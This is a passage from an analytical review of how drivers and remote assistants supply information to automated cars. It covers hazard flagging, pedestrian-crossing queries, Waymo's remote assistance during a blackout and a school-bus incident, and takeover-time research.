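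The researchers also had to discard 20 of the 135 clips because a slow connection between the simulator and iTFA sometimes made the car oversteer during lane changes. They report that the discarded clips were spread equally over the three sessions, which limits the bias. But the remaining clips may under-represent lane changes, which are one of the main manoeuvres a flag can trigger.

The published statistics don't fit the study's design. A test's degrees of freedom reflect how many independent values it uses. A paired t-test on 15 people who each experience two conditions has 14 degrees of freedom, but the paper reports 18 for both headway results. Eighteen would fit a comparison of two separate groups of ten. That comparison, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, gives t values of 4.64 and 3.42, very close to the reported 4.71 and 3.40.

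The paper reports F(2, 30) for the time before drawing level, but three sessions with 15 people should give F(2, 28). The reported figure fits 16 people, as does the average of 9.75 flags, since 15 whole numbers can average 9.73 or 9.80 but not 9.75. Missing clips or an adjustment for them might explain some of these differences.

The benefit may still be real, because treating one set of people as two groups often makes a test less likely to find a difference. But it is unclear how many people's data went into each comparison. The fall from 7.0 to 4.8 is a promising sign that flags changed the driving, but it doesn't give designers a reliable estimate of the benefit's size.

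### Why about half the flags changed nothing

A flag that doesn't change the plan isn't always a failure. If the flagged vehicle is fast and far ahead, it can move over without the ego vehicle adjusting. Some participants also flagged the same scene more than once. If the first flag changes the plan and the second doesn't, the success rate for that scene is 50% even though the driver got a response.

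Other flags had no effect because of limits built into iTFA. Its planner ignored vehicles more than 100 metres away, however likely they were to cut in. When the ego vehicle brakes at a deceleration of a to match the speed of a vehicle that is Δv slower, the gap between them shrinks by Δv² / 2a. With gentle braking at 1 m/s², the gap shrinks by 32 metres for the truck that is 8 m/s slower, so a 100-metre limit leaves plenty of room. It shrinks by 200 metres for one that is 20 m/s slower, so gentle braking is no longer enough by the time iTFA considers that truck.

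iTFA also assumed that vehicles obey lane markings. If a driver flagged a merging vehicle before the broken line began, the software registered the flag but blocked the forecast of a lane change. This is the same problem as a rule that gives jaywalking zero probability, except that the driver has now supplied the missing possibility and the rule still excludes it. The driver may not even have been predicting an illegal move, only that the vehicle would merge once the line allowed it.

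In other cases, the planner took the forecast into account but still rated its existing plan as the best compromise between safety, speed and comfort. A driver who wanted more space might disagree, but flagging the vehicle again would not change how the planner weighed those three goals.

Each cause needs a different remedy:

| Why the car didn't respond | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| The current plan already leaves enough room | Show the driver that it does |
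| The vehicle is too far away | Keep the flag and apply it when the vehicle comes within range |
| A lane-marking rule blocks the forecast | Keep the flag until the broken line starts, or let it raise the chance of an illegal move |
| The planner has different priorities from the driver | Let the driver ask for more space or choose a manoeuvre |

Wang and colleagues suggest a remedy similar to the last one, in which drivers choose whether the car should only take the marked vehicle into account or follow a manoeuvre the driver proposes. Four participants also wanted the option of more direct control.

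Drivers couldn't tell these causes apart. Eleven of the 15 said the car's behaviour after a flag was sometimes unclear, and nine found it annoying or confusing when nothing noticeable happened. Eight found it intuitive to select vehicles by gaze, but five found the double tap impractical and unnatural, and three associated it with sounding the horn. Four would have preferred a button near their resting hand. Six appreciated being able to influence the car without having to check the surrounding traffic, while four felt obliged to keep helping it. One driver said, "If I start indicating all the time, it does not feel automated."

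These complaints may have cancelled out any benefit in the questionnaires. The average user-experience score was 4.90 with flags, compared with 4.69 in the session before and 4.65 in the session after. Neither this difference nor the change in trust was significant, but with only fifteen participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. Drivers also had less to improve because the baseline car was already rated "good" and reacted promptly once another vehicle started to move over.

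### Can a flag make the car less safe?

Flagging a hazard that isn't there can endanger the car behind, although Wang and colleagues claim that a flag can't compromise safety. Leaving the manoeuvre to the car protects only against a bad choice of manoeuvre, and only if the system detects the vehicles around it.

Suppose the ego vehicle slows by 8 m/s for a flagged truck that stays in its lane. The driver behind reacts 1.5 seconds late and then brakes in the same way. The gap between the two cars shrinks by

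8 m/s × 1.5 s = 12 m

The gap to the car behind shrinks from 30 metres to 18. If the driver behind is distracted and reacts four seconds late, the gap would shrink by 32 metres and the cars would collide. Slowing for a real cut-in carries the same risk, but it also helps prevent a collision with the car cutting in.

A false flag could also make an occupied space seem free. If the planner treats the truck's departure from the right lane as certain, it may treat that lane as available a few seconds later. Wang and colleagues report no case of this, and a planner that keeps its distance from the truck's measured position should avoid this error. A team should still test for it, and for flags that attach to the wrong vehicle.

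Abrupt lane changes were a more immediate problem. Five of the 15 participants disliked how quickly the car responded to a flag, either because they didn't know what was around them or because the response felt too urgent. The screen didn't show vehicles behind the car, which made it harder for them to check their surroundings. Even a lane change that is safe according to the sensors might alarm a driver, who might then grab the wheel partway through. When a cut-in is uncertain, the car could first slow down slightly and change lanes only if further evidence supports the flag.

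The most worrying case may be a correct flag that doesn't change the car's plan. In the prototype, the success sound and red highlight confirmed only that the software had selected a vehicle. If the lane-marking rule then blocked the forecast, the driver would have heard the success sound but the plan would stay the same. A driver who waits to see whether the flag has worked may lose the chance to brake gently.

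The acknowledgement should therefore distinguish between "I know which vehicle you mean", "I am changing the plan" and "I can't use this".

### Showing drivers when a flag is needed

A driver needs to know what the system predicts the truck will do before deciding whether to flag it. In the 2022 prototype, a red arrow appeared beside a vehicle when iTFA's forecast of a lane change passed a threshold. Several participants said the arrow was too small and easy to miss. Drivers might therefore flag a cut-in that the system had already predicted, or assume that it had predicted one when it hadn't.

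In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested larger displays with 48 drivers in a simulator. A head-up display, which projects graphics onto the driver's view of the road, showed boxes around the objects the car had detected, a green line for its planned path, both or neither. When the car failed without warning, a box was missing, the line ran through the hazard, or both. Showing what the car had detected improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while showing its planned path built the most trust.

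Those drivers had to take over, not flag a vehicle, so the study doesn't show which display would produce better flags. The truck example also involves a different failure. iTFA detects the truck, so the display would draw the usual box around it, but iTFA doesn't forecast that the truck will move over. The display would need to show such a forecast directly, perhaps with a large arrow on the truck meaning "expected to cut in". The planned path could then show whether the car was making room.

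Displays can also hide what drivers are supposed to notice. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) warns that a box around a pedestrian may draw attention but obscure their posture and small movements, which are among the cues a driver might use to correct the machine.

A better view of the forecasts does not necessarily increase trust. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, found that people rated displays related to forecasts worse than displays of what the car had detected or planned. When people disliked a display, they also judged the car to be less capable. The results also suggested that people generally trusted automated cars too much. If a display reveals real gaps in the forecast, a drop in trust may be an improvement, because the driver has learned when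 to watch more carefully. Designers should therefore measure whether drivers flag the right vehicles, and treat higher trust as a separate question.

### Speech, and gaze without a signal

Speech can carry more information than a button. "That truck's lane is ending" identifies the vehicle and gives a reason, which a system that understands language could check against its camera images. A driver could also say "keep away from that car" or "the one ahead is going to brake", which Honda's flag cannot express. But speaking takes longer than pressing a button, and if the car is closing on a hazard at 20 m/s, the gap shrinks by 40 metres during a two-second sentence. A car could accept a button press immediately and let the driver add the reason afterwards.

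Much of what a passenger might say to a car is an instruction, not a forecast. Tscharn, Latoschik and colleagues (2017), in *Stop over There*, combined speech with pointing so that people could ask an automated car to stop at a certain place or take a certain parking space. People could also use speech and pointing to identify a hazard, but the software would have to tell the two uses apart, since "that space" might mean a place to park or a place a car is about to pull out of.

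A car could also read the driver's gaze continuously, so that the driver wouldn't need to signal deliberately. Armgren and Kupferschmied (2026), in *Fusion of Human Context for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, added gaze and other data from a driver-monitoring camera to a model that forecasts a car's path over 3.5 seconds. The average error was 2.1% lower than without those data. However, the model forecast the path of the driver's own car, not the movements of other vehicles. People look where they intend to go, so some improvement is unsurprising. It's much less clear whether a driver's glance at a truck would help a model forecast the truck's movements.

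Other work uses gaze for different purposes. In a study of how drivers confirm manoeuvres, Illgner, Miličić and Baumann examined whether drivers of a Level 2 car look towards its planned path after checking for crossing traffic. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (2025) proposes a system that detects where the driver is looking during an unexpected takeover request and uses visual and sound cues to direct attention to the hazard, so the information goes from the car to the driver.

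A glance is hard to treat as a flag because drivers look at vehicles for many reasons. A driver may watch a truck because it seems about to cut in, or to confirm that it is staying put. Suppose drivers look at 90% of the trucks that cut in and 60% of those that don't. A glance then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raises a 5% forecast of a cut-in to about 7%. Setting the forecast to 100% after every glance would make the car brake constantly. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* points out that even precise eye tracking may not reliably show which object the driver is attending to.

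Gaze may be more useful for interpreting a driver's silence, because an eye tracker can show whether the driver has looked towards the truck. If the driver hasn't, the lack of a flag shouldn't lower the forecast. A glance doesn't prove that the driver has understood the scene, so silence after a glance should lower the forecast less than silence from a driver known to be paying attention.

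## Having the machine ask a person when its forecast is uncertain

A flag works only if someone is watching the road and thinks to give one. If the system can detect that its forecast is uncertain, it can ask a person instead. The person can then do something else between questions, and the car can prepare a safe response while it waits for the answer.

### Treating every doubtful pedestrian as about to cross

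A system that brakes for almost everyone who might cross the road will also brake for many people who are only standing there. If engineers make it less cautious, it will miss some who cross. Kuribayashi and colleagues choose the cautious setting and use a person to remove the false alarms:

1. The system estimates how likely each pedestrian is to cross.
2. It handles clear cases by itself, whether the pedestrian is almost certain to cross or almost certain not to.
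3. It treats a doubtful pedestrian as about to cross and plans to stop.
4. It sounds an alarm, marks the pedestrian on a screen and lets the person change the forecast to "not cross".
5. If the person does this in time, the car keeps its speed. If not, it brakes.

When the machine asks about one pedestrian at one moment, the person doesn't have to search for hazards it has missed. The machine also doesn't ask about clear cases, so a careless answer can't spoil a forecast that was already good.

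This method misses confident mistakes, because the system asks only when its forecast is uncertain. If it gives a pedestrian a 0.5% chance of crossing, it won't ask anyone about her, even if she is about to step out. The system in the Tempe crash did not model pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so it could not have flagged that possibility as uncertain.

The number of mistakes that escape in this way depends on which forecasts count as doubtful. Suppose a car passes 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 100 cross in front of it. The figures are invented:

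| Forecast chance of crossing | Pedestrians | Number who cross |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 9,000 | 9 |
| 1% to 5% | 700 | 14 |
| 5% to 80% | 250 | 32 |
| Above 80% | 50 | 45 |

If the car asks about every pedestrian it gives a 5% to 80% chance of crossing, it asks 250 questions, and 23 pedestrians it rated below 5% cross. Lowering the lower limit to 1% reduces these missed crossings to nine but raises the number of questions to 950. The share of questions about someone who will cross also falls, from 13% to 5%. The person answering would then see about 19 pedestrians who don't cross for each one who does, and may stop looking carefully.

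Better calibration wouldn't remove the last nine, because the forecast of "below 1%" was already correct for the group (9 in 9,000 is 0.1%). The car still needs its own emergency braking for them. Kuribayashi and colleagues decided before their experiment which pedestrians would count as doubtful, and left the method of choosing whom to ask about for future work.

### Eighteen people playing Tetris

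In the experiment, 18 licensed drivers aged 22 to 55 rode in a simulated automated car travelling through a town at 40 to 50 km/h. They played Tetris on a phone, with extra snacks as a prize for the three best players. After 90 to 120 seconds of play, an alarm drew their attention to a pedestrian. Some pedestrians stood beside a parked car, looking at a phone or facing away from the road. Others stood at the roadside and meant to cross. The car always predicted that the pedestrian would cross and planned to stop.

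Each participant tried four ways of responding:

- **Pedal:** press the accelerator to keep the car from slowing, with no display of what the system had recognised.
- **Pedal with display:** do the same, with a screen that showed the system's forecast and planned path.
- **Button:** press a button on the steering wheel to switch the forecast between "cross" and "not cross", using the same screen.
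- **Touchscreen:** tap the marked pedestrian on the screen to switch the forecast.

Drivers override the system with the pedal and inform it with the button or touchscreen. When a pedestrian meant to cross, the right response was to do nothing.

| Method | Accuracy | Stopped for a standing pedestrian | Drove past a crossing pedestrian | Speed fluctuation | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
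| Pedal | 0.89 | 7 of 53 | 4 of 54 | 8.77 km/h | 3.50 |
| Pedal with display | 0.87 | 10 of 57 | 6 of 54 | 8.70 km/h | 3.06 |
| Button | 0.79 | 14 of 53 | 8 of 53 | 8.70 km/h | 1.61 |
| Touchscreen | 0.91 | 5 of 53 | 4 of 53 | 7.10 km/h | 1.83 |

The published counts for the pedal with display give 0.86, slightly below the stated 0.87. Speed fluctuation is the standard deviation of the car's speed over the last 50 metres before a standing pedestrian, so a lower figure means a smoother drive.

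The touchscreen gave a significantly smoother drive than any other method. Kuribayashi and colleagues take this as support for having drivers inform the car rather than control it. But drivers also used the button to inform the car, and it gave no smoother a drive than the pedal and was the least accurate method. The results therefore support this touchscreen more than they support informing the car in general. The touchscreen was also more accurate than the plain pedal, but only by about two trials in a hundred.

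Kuribayashi and colleagues suspect that the button did badly because it divided people's attention. Participants using the button had to find the pedestrian on the screen and then respond somewhere else, whereas on the touchscreen they responded where they were already looking. The pedal was slightly less accurate when the screen was added, which fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't track gaze. Some participants also said the box around the pedestrian made the pedestrian harder to see, and some wanted to enlarge the picture.

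People rated the button and the touchscreen as less work than the plain pedal. This is unsurprising, since they had to hold the pedal down until the car had passed the pedestrian, while the other two needed only a press or a tap. The button was their favourite method but the least accurate, and the plain pedal was the second most accurate even though they liked it least. A team that chose by user preference would have picked the button, with which the car drove past crossing pedestrians twice as often as with the plain pedal or the touchscreen.

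In the accuracy scores, an unnecessary stop counts the same as a failure to give way. If nobody had responded to any alarm, the car would have stopped every time. Its accuracy would have been only about 0.50, but it would never have driven past someone who meant to cross. With the touchscreen, people prevented 48 unnecessary stops and caused four failures to give way, or 12 stops prevented per failure. With the button, they prevented fewer than five per failure.

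Those failures might not all have been collisions. The researchers had scripted the crossing pedestrians to walk only after the car stopped. The simulator also lacked the emergency braking they planned as a backup, so nothing overrode the person's answer.

At 50 km/h, such a backstop can stop the car in time after a wrong answer only if the pedestrian starts to move while the car is at least about 18 metres away. The car travels about 7 metres if the system takes half a second to react, then another 11 metres while braking as hard as it can, at about 8.9 m/s².

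### How early the car has to ask

In the Nagoya experiment, the alarm came six seconds before the car began to brake. The car then slowed at 0.25 g, or about 2.45 m/s², to stop 10 metres short of the pedestrian. For speed v, notice t and deceleration a, the distance at which it has to ask is

distance = v × t + v² / 2a + 10 m

At 50 km/h, which is 13.89 m/s, this gives

83.3 m + 39.4 m + 10 m ≈ 133 m

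So the alarm comes when the pedestrian is about 133 metres away. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall fills about 0.7 degrees of the driver's view, roughly a third of the width of a thumb held at arm's length. The driver would struggle to see whether someone that far away is looking at a phone or at the traffic.

The driver doesn't have to answer at once. By the end of the six seconds the car is about 50 metres from the pedestrian, who looks more than two and a half times as large as at the start. Waiting makes the judgement easier, but an answer that comes too late won't prevent the braking.

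An early answer can also go out of date. At a constant speed, the car reaches the pedestrian more than nine seconds after the alarm. A pedestrian absorbed in a phone when the alarm sounds may put it away and step off the kerb before then. Participants could change their answer until the car had passed, but a person who has gone back to Tetris is unlikely to notice that the answer needs changing. The system should therefore treat the answer as evidence about the pedestrian at the moment the person gave it, and return to its cautious forecast if the pedestrian turns or moves towards the road.

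The distance grows quickly with speed:

| Speed | Travelled in six seconds | Braking distance plus 10 m | Distance at which the car must ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 50 m | 24 m | 74 m |
| 50 km/h | 83 m | 49 m | 133 m |
| 80 km/h | 133 m | 111 m | 244 m |

Kuribayashi and colleagues acknowledge that current sensors may not recognise pedestrians far enough away to give six seconds' notice. If a car can recognise them at only 100 metres, it can give 3.6 seconds' notice at 50 km/h and 5.8 seconds at 40 km/h. Slowing down a little on streets with many pedestrians may therefore improve drivers' answers more than a better screen would.

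### Naming an object or choosing an action

The Nagoya system asks for a forecast, but a car can also ask what something is or what it should do. *ORIAS* (Colley, Askari and colleagues, 2021) compared these last two kinds of question. Twenty people rode through a simulated German town in a car that failed to classify eight road signs. Participants picked the sign from a list on one drive and picked an action, such as slowing down, on the other.

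Participants named an average of 6.75 of the eight signs correctly but chose the correct action for only 4.5. Much of this gap came from how the answers were marked. "Irrelevant" is a sensible answer to a sign that doesn't apply to cars, and when the researchers accepted "irrelevant" and "ignore" as correct, the averages rose to 7.30 for naming and 6.80 for choosing the action, a smaller but still statistically significant difference. Participants also found naming less mentally demanding and trusted that version more, although they felt more powerful when they chose the action.

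Choosing an action is harder because it depends on the surroundings as well as the sign. When the researchers asked what command people would give for a sign warning of children, one participant said to ignore it because no children were visible. Another driver might reasonably slow down. If the car records only the command "ignore", the record won't show whether the sign was irrelevant or the street was empty, and the car will have no instruction to slow down if a child appears.

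A question on a screen can also draw people's attention away from the contextual cues they were supposed to contribute. An earlier version, Walch, Colley and Weber's *CooperationCaptcha*, asked drivers to label unrecognised objects. According to Colley and colleagues, 25 of its 28 participants reported looking only at the screen and never at the road scene. They did poorly on objects that required understanding the wider situation, such as traffic lights. ORIAS replaced the still picture with a live view, which helps only when the relevant cue is in view.

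Participants took about six seconds to answer either kind of question, which was within the ten seconds that Colley and colleagues had calculated they would have before the car stopped, but too late to keep it from slowing. The calculation assumed that the car detects an unknown object at 100 metres while travelling at 50 km/h. If it brakes at 2.5 m/s², it can keep its speed for 4.4 seconds and then takes another 5.6 to stop. After 5.9 seconds, the average answer time for naming, the car would already have slowed by about 13 km/h. One participant felt that the falling speed put pressure on them to decide. The simulated roads had no other traffic, so participants didn't have to worry about a car behind them.

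If the driver never answers, ORIAS stops the car, preferably at the kerb, and asks the driver to take over. The earlier version would eventually have driven on as if it had recognised the object. Colley and colleagues rightly objected that driving on won't always be possible on a real road. ORIAS would also check answers for plausibility, so a driver couldn't make it accept a limit of 100 km/h on a town street. But a plausible mistake, such as calling a give-way sign irrelevant, could pass the check.

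Colley and colleagues doubted that naming would work for pedestrians, because the driver would have to describe which way the person would move or whether they would stop. They thought choosing the car's action would be easier for the driver. The Nagoya design avoids this difficulty by marking one pedestrian and asking only whether they will cross. The driver can then supply a forecast with one tap and leave the manoeuvre to the car.

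### Asking someone who isn't in the car

Driverless taxis and trucks already send questions to remote assistants. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works, and their replies describe several versions of it.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck may request help with, for example, an unusual road closure, and that it follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to reach safety, for example by pulling off the freeway. May Mobility's assistants can suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the car's usual limits, and the car can reject, adjust or delay them. As a last resort, Tesla also lets its staff go beyond assistance and drive a car remotely, at no more than 10 mph.

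In its letter to the senator, Waymo describes requests that range from checking whether a car is clean or occupied to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Its assistants answer a request and return to a pool to wait for the next one, which may come from a different car. They don't monitor particular cars. Waymo's cars may send a request even when they could confidently proceed, and they usually resolve the question themselves. An answer takes seconds on average, so Waymo doesn't use assistants to avoid imminent collisions.

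A Waymo car can also reject the answer. The company gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car could check the suggestion against its own sensors, which had detected the cyclist. But when a car asks about a fact it can't establish for itself, it may have nothing reliable to check the answer against.

### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

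In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one assistant for about 43 vehicles. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines.

The median one-way signal delay was about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats such delays as a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The report acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance, so the 300-millisecond figure is of limited use there. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds but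 83 metres in the six seconds that a person may need to answer. The time a person takes to understand the scene is therefore likely to matter much more than the network delay, unless the connection fails.

None of the seven companies told the senator how often its vehicles ask for help. Without that figure, outsiders cannot judge whether 70 assistants are enough. The number needed at any moment is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. If each of 3,000 cars asks once every 30 minutes and each answer takes 20 seconds, the cars send 100 requests per minute and keep about 33 assistants busy. If 829 of those cars start asking every three minutes, the total rises to nearly 350 requests per minute, which would require about 116 assistants.

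A power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed the usual number, and answers slowed down. Some cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

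Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside assistance. Waymo says this count includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, not only by dark signals. The cars drove away by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. In the remaining cases, staff or others had to retrieve the car. First responders moved two cars.

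Waiting for confirmation is a cautious choice for one car at one junction, but when dozens of cars do it at the same time, they can block roads that emergency services need. A designer who relies on a cautious default therefore has to test it with the whole fleet asking for confirmation at once. Waymo has since added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can now mark an area as having a blackout so that cars there ask less often. One person who knows about the power cut can then give hundreds of cars information that they would otherwise have requested separately.

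### When the assistant is wrong

In the Austin school bus incident of January 2026, the cautious default worked at first, and the NTSB found that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car drove on after a human assistant wrongly answered "No" to its question about a school bus with active signals.

While the car waited, four other vehicles passed the bus illegally. If the assistant saw them, they may have made the signals look inactive, but NTSB has not yet determined a cause. The wording of the question may also have contributed. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off, and a person who was unsure about either had no obvious way to say so. Two separate questions, each with "can't tell" as an option, would give the car more information.

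Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The incident does show that the option to reject an answer is not enough. The car could detect that its path past the bus was physically clear, so a check for collisions would probably have found nothing wrong. The danger was that children might be about to cross, which is what the signals meant and what the car had asked about.

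The office also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed. Neither seems likely to be the main explanation. The car was stationary, and the stop arms were still out when it drove past, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered. The assistant was in Michigan, whereas the Waymo assistants without US licences work abroad.

The incident was one of several in Austin. A month earlier, Waymo had notified regulators of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that another Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March.

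One confirmed mistake isn't enough to estimate how often assistants are wrong, because the number of questions is secret. Even a low error rate could matter, since Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week. If each ride led to one question and assistants got one in 1,000 wrong, they would give about 400 wrong answers a week. Many would be harmless, such as a mistake about a dirty seat, so a company should measure the error rate separately for each type of question. At Tesla, experienced staff already review a random selection of requests to check whether the assistant acted correctly. For rare but dangerous cases, a company could also slip recorded scenes with known answers, such as buses with their stop arms out, into the assistants' normal work.

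## Taking control from the machine

A flag, or an answer from a remote assistant, helps only if the system can use it and still has time to act. Steering or braking doesn't depend on the system interpreting new information, so overriding is the right choice when the system can't use the information or can't act on it soon enough.

Honda's flag, for example, attaches to a vehicle that the software is already tracking. If a child runs out from between parked cars and the sensors haven't detected her, the driver has nothing to flag and has to brake. The driver also has to brake when a hazard is too close for the system to replan, or when a Level 2 driver, who is responsible for supervising the car, has any doubt about its response.

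Overriding also demands more of the driver than flagging a truck does. The driver has to choose a manoeuvre, check for other vehicles and carry it out, perhaps after half an hour of not driving.

### How long a takeover takes

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from a takeover request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the driver's first steering, braking or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 76 metres in that time, then needs about 48 more to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s².

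Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions, and the longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

A takeover has five steps. The experiments mostly timed the whole sequence up to the driver's first input, but differences between conditions suggest what slows each step. The match between effects and steps is approximate.

| Step | What the driver does | Effect on average takeover time |
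|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees the hazard or registers the request | 0.58 s shorter with a request than without one; 1.41 s shorter if the request uses sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal |
| Understand | Works out what is wrong and where everyone is | 0.49 s longer with other traffic around; 1.00 s shorter the second time |
| Decide | Chooses between braking and steering | 1.35 s longer when the situation allows more time |
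| Act | Moves hands and feet to the controls | 1.33 s longer if the driver is holding a device |
| Stabilise | Settles into the right speed and lane position | Not included in takeover time |

The figures for sound, vibration and traffic come from five or fewer studies each.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, which is often sensible because they use the extra seconds to check mirrors or adjust their seating position. Some studies found that drivers who were rushed or mentally loaded responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Tuning a car for the shortest takeover time may therefore make takeovers worse.

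Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates the effects of different factors on takeover time. It predicts an average of 2.15 seconds in a Level 3 car when the situation is urgent, the request is audible, the driver is looking at a task that isn't handheld, and there are no other road users to consider. Holding a device raises this to 2.71 seconds, and having to consider other road users raises it to 2.58. The effects multiply in this model, so a driver in both situations would take about 3.25 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 31 metres in the extra 1.1 seconds.

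For Level 2, the same model gives 1.62 seconds. If impact is two seconds away, the average driver touches the controls with less than 0.4 seconds left. An override that late may reduce the impact speed, but it often won't prevent the crash.

Average takeover times are a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give drivers. Conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. The published means usually left out drivers who never reacted, which makes the averages look better than they should. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Most tested the same people repeatedly, and drivers were about a second faster the second time.

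Drivers also need time to steady the car after they first touch the controls. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which drivers needed another 25 to 30 seconds after responding to regain stable control. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost 700 metres in 25 seconds. A driver who takes over because of a merging truck may still be regaining stable control when the truck is well behind.

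### Watching the hazard and still hitting it

Car makers often try to keep Level 2 drivers ready by checking that their eyes are on the road and hands on the wheel. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this is enough. In three test-track experiments, 106 people supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

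Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the car or bag while looking at it, despite instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibilities. With 76 people, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. The figure also combines crashes into the car and the bag, and some drivers may have been less worried about hitting a bag.

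Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act. To override the automation, a driver must predict both what the hazard will do and how their own car will respond. A driver can correctly predict that a stationary car will stay where it is and still crash because they expect the automation to brake, which is an understandable expectation after 30 minutes without a mistake.

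Drivers in *Shift the gaze*, a simulator study by Illgner, Miličić and Baumann, did much better than those on the test track. The Level 2 car twice tried to pull out in front of a vehicle that had priority, and every driver who faced this braked in time. But this car made mistakes throughout the 50-minute drive. It misread three red lights and one green one, and its steering failed four times. Average trust fell from 4.37 to 3.66 over the session. These drivers had good reason to expect errors, while those on the test track had just watched the car drive well for half an hour. Drivers may therefore supervise a car's failures worst when those failures are rare.

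Supervising also delays the response of drivers who do act. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, another simulator study, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with hands-off automation than when driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. Most had responded to hazards proactively when driving manually.

### When the system gives no warning

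Wang and colleagues' head-up display study tested 48 drivers on silent failures, in which the car issues no takeover request when something is wrong. Each driver supervised a Level 2 car on one simulated drive through a town, during which it failed silently six times. Three of the hazards were visible, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The other three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind an advertising board, but the driver could see the board from about 60 metres away.

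Each driver saw boxes around detected objects, a line showing the planned path, both, or neither. A failure appeared as a missing box or a line running through the hazard. The table compares each display with no display. The average scores were 5.2 for awareness and 45.7 for trust.

| Display | Awareness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.61 higher | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 higher |
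| Both | No significant difference | 20.8 higher |

The increase in trust is worrying because the car failed six times in one drive. A line that makes the car seem purposeful may reassure drivers even when its plan is wrong.

The drivers took over in time in 186 of the 218 trials in the published results, or 85%. Forty-eight drivers with six failures each should give 288 trials, so about a quarter are missing from this count. The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. Wang and colleagues then used a second model to test for an indirect effect, in which a display raises awareness and awareness in turn makes a takeover more likely. For the boxes, the calculation is

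0.840 (display to awareness) × 0.512 (awareness to takeover) ≈ 0.43

In this model, all three displays had a significant indirect effect. But a designer needs to know the total, which also includes any effect that doesn't pass through awareness:

| Display | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | About 0 |
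| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

These numbers are on the model's own scale, not percentages, and the direct effects are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Still, the best estimate is that the planned path didn't help drivers take over at all. The boxes are more promising, but drivers rated their awareness after each event, and someone who has just caught a hazard may remember having been more aware than they were.

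The surroundings mattered far more than the display. The odds of a successful takeover at night were about a fifteenth of the daytime odds. They were about nine times as high for visible hazards as for hidden ones, and drivers responded to visible hazards about a second earlier. Wang and colleagues' results show awareness 0.25 points lower at night, although they describe a "night-time vigilance effect" in which drivers were more aware in the dark. Drivers' tendency to tense their muscles in preparation did increase at night.

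Drivers had an average of 1.1 seconds left when they took over. At 50 km/h that is about 15 metres, barely enough for a full emergency stop on a dry road. The simulator paused as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way. A takeover therefore counted as a success if the driver reached the controls in time, and no driver had to complete the manoeuvre.

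Displaying the system's uncertainty can also support an override. Wang and colleagues left numerical confidence scores off their boxes to avoid overloading drivers. That concern seems reasonable, since Colley, Rädler and colleagues found that people rated forecast displays poorly. A more basic limitation is that an uncertainty display can't reveal a mistake made with high confidence, and neither can a system that requests help only when its confidence is low.

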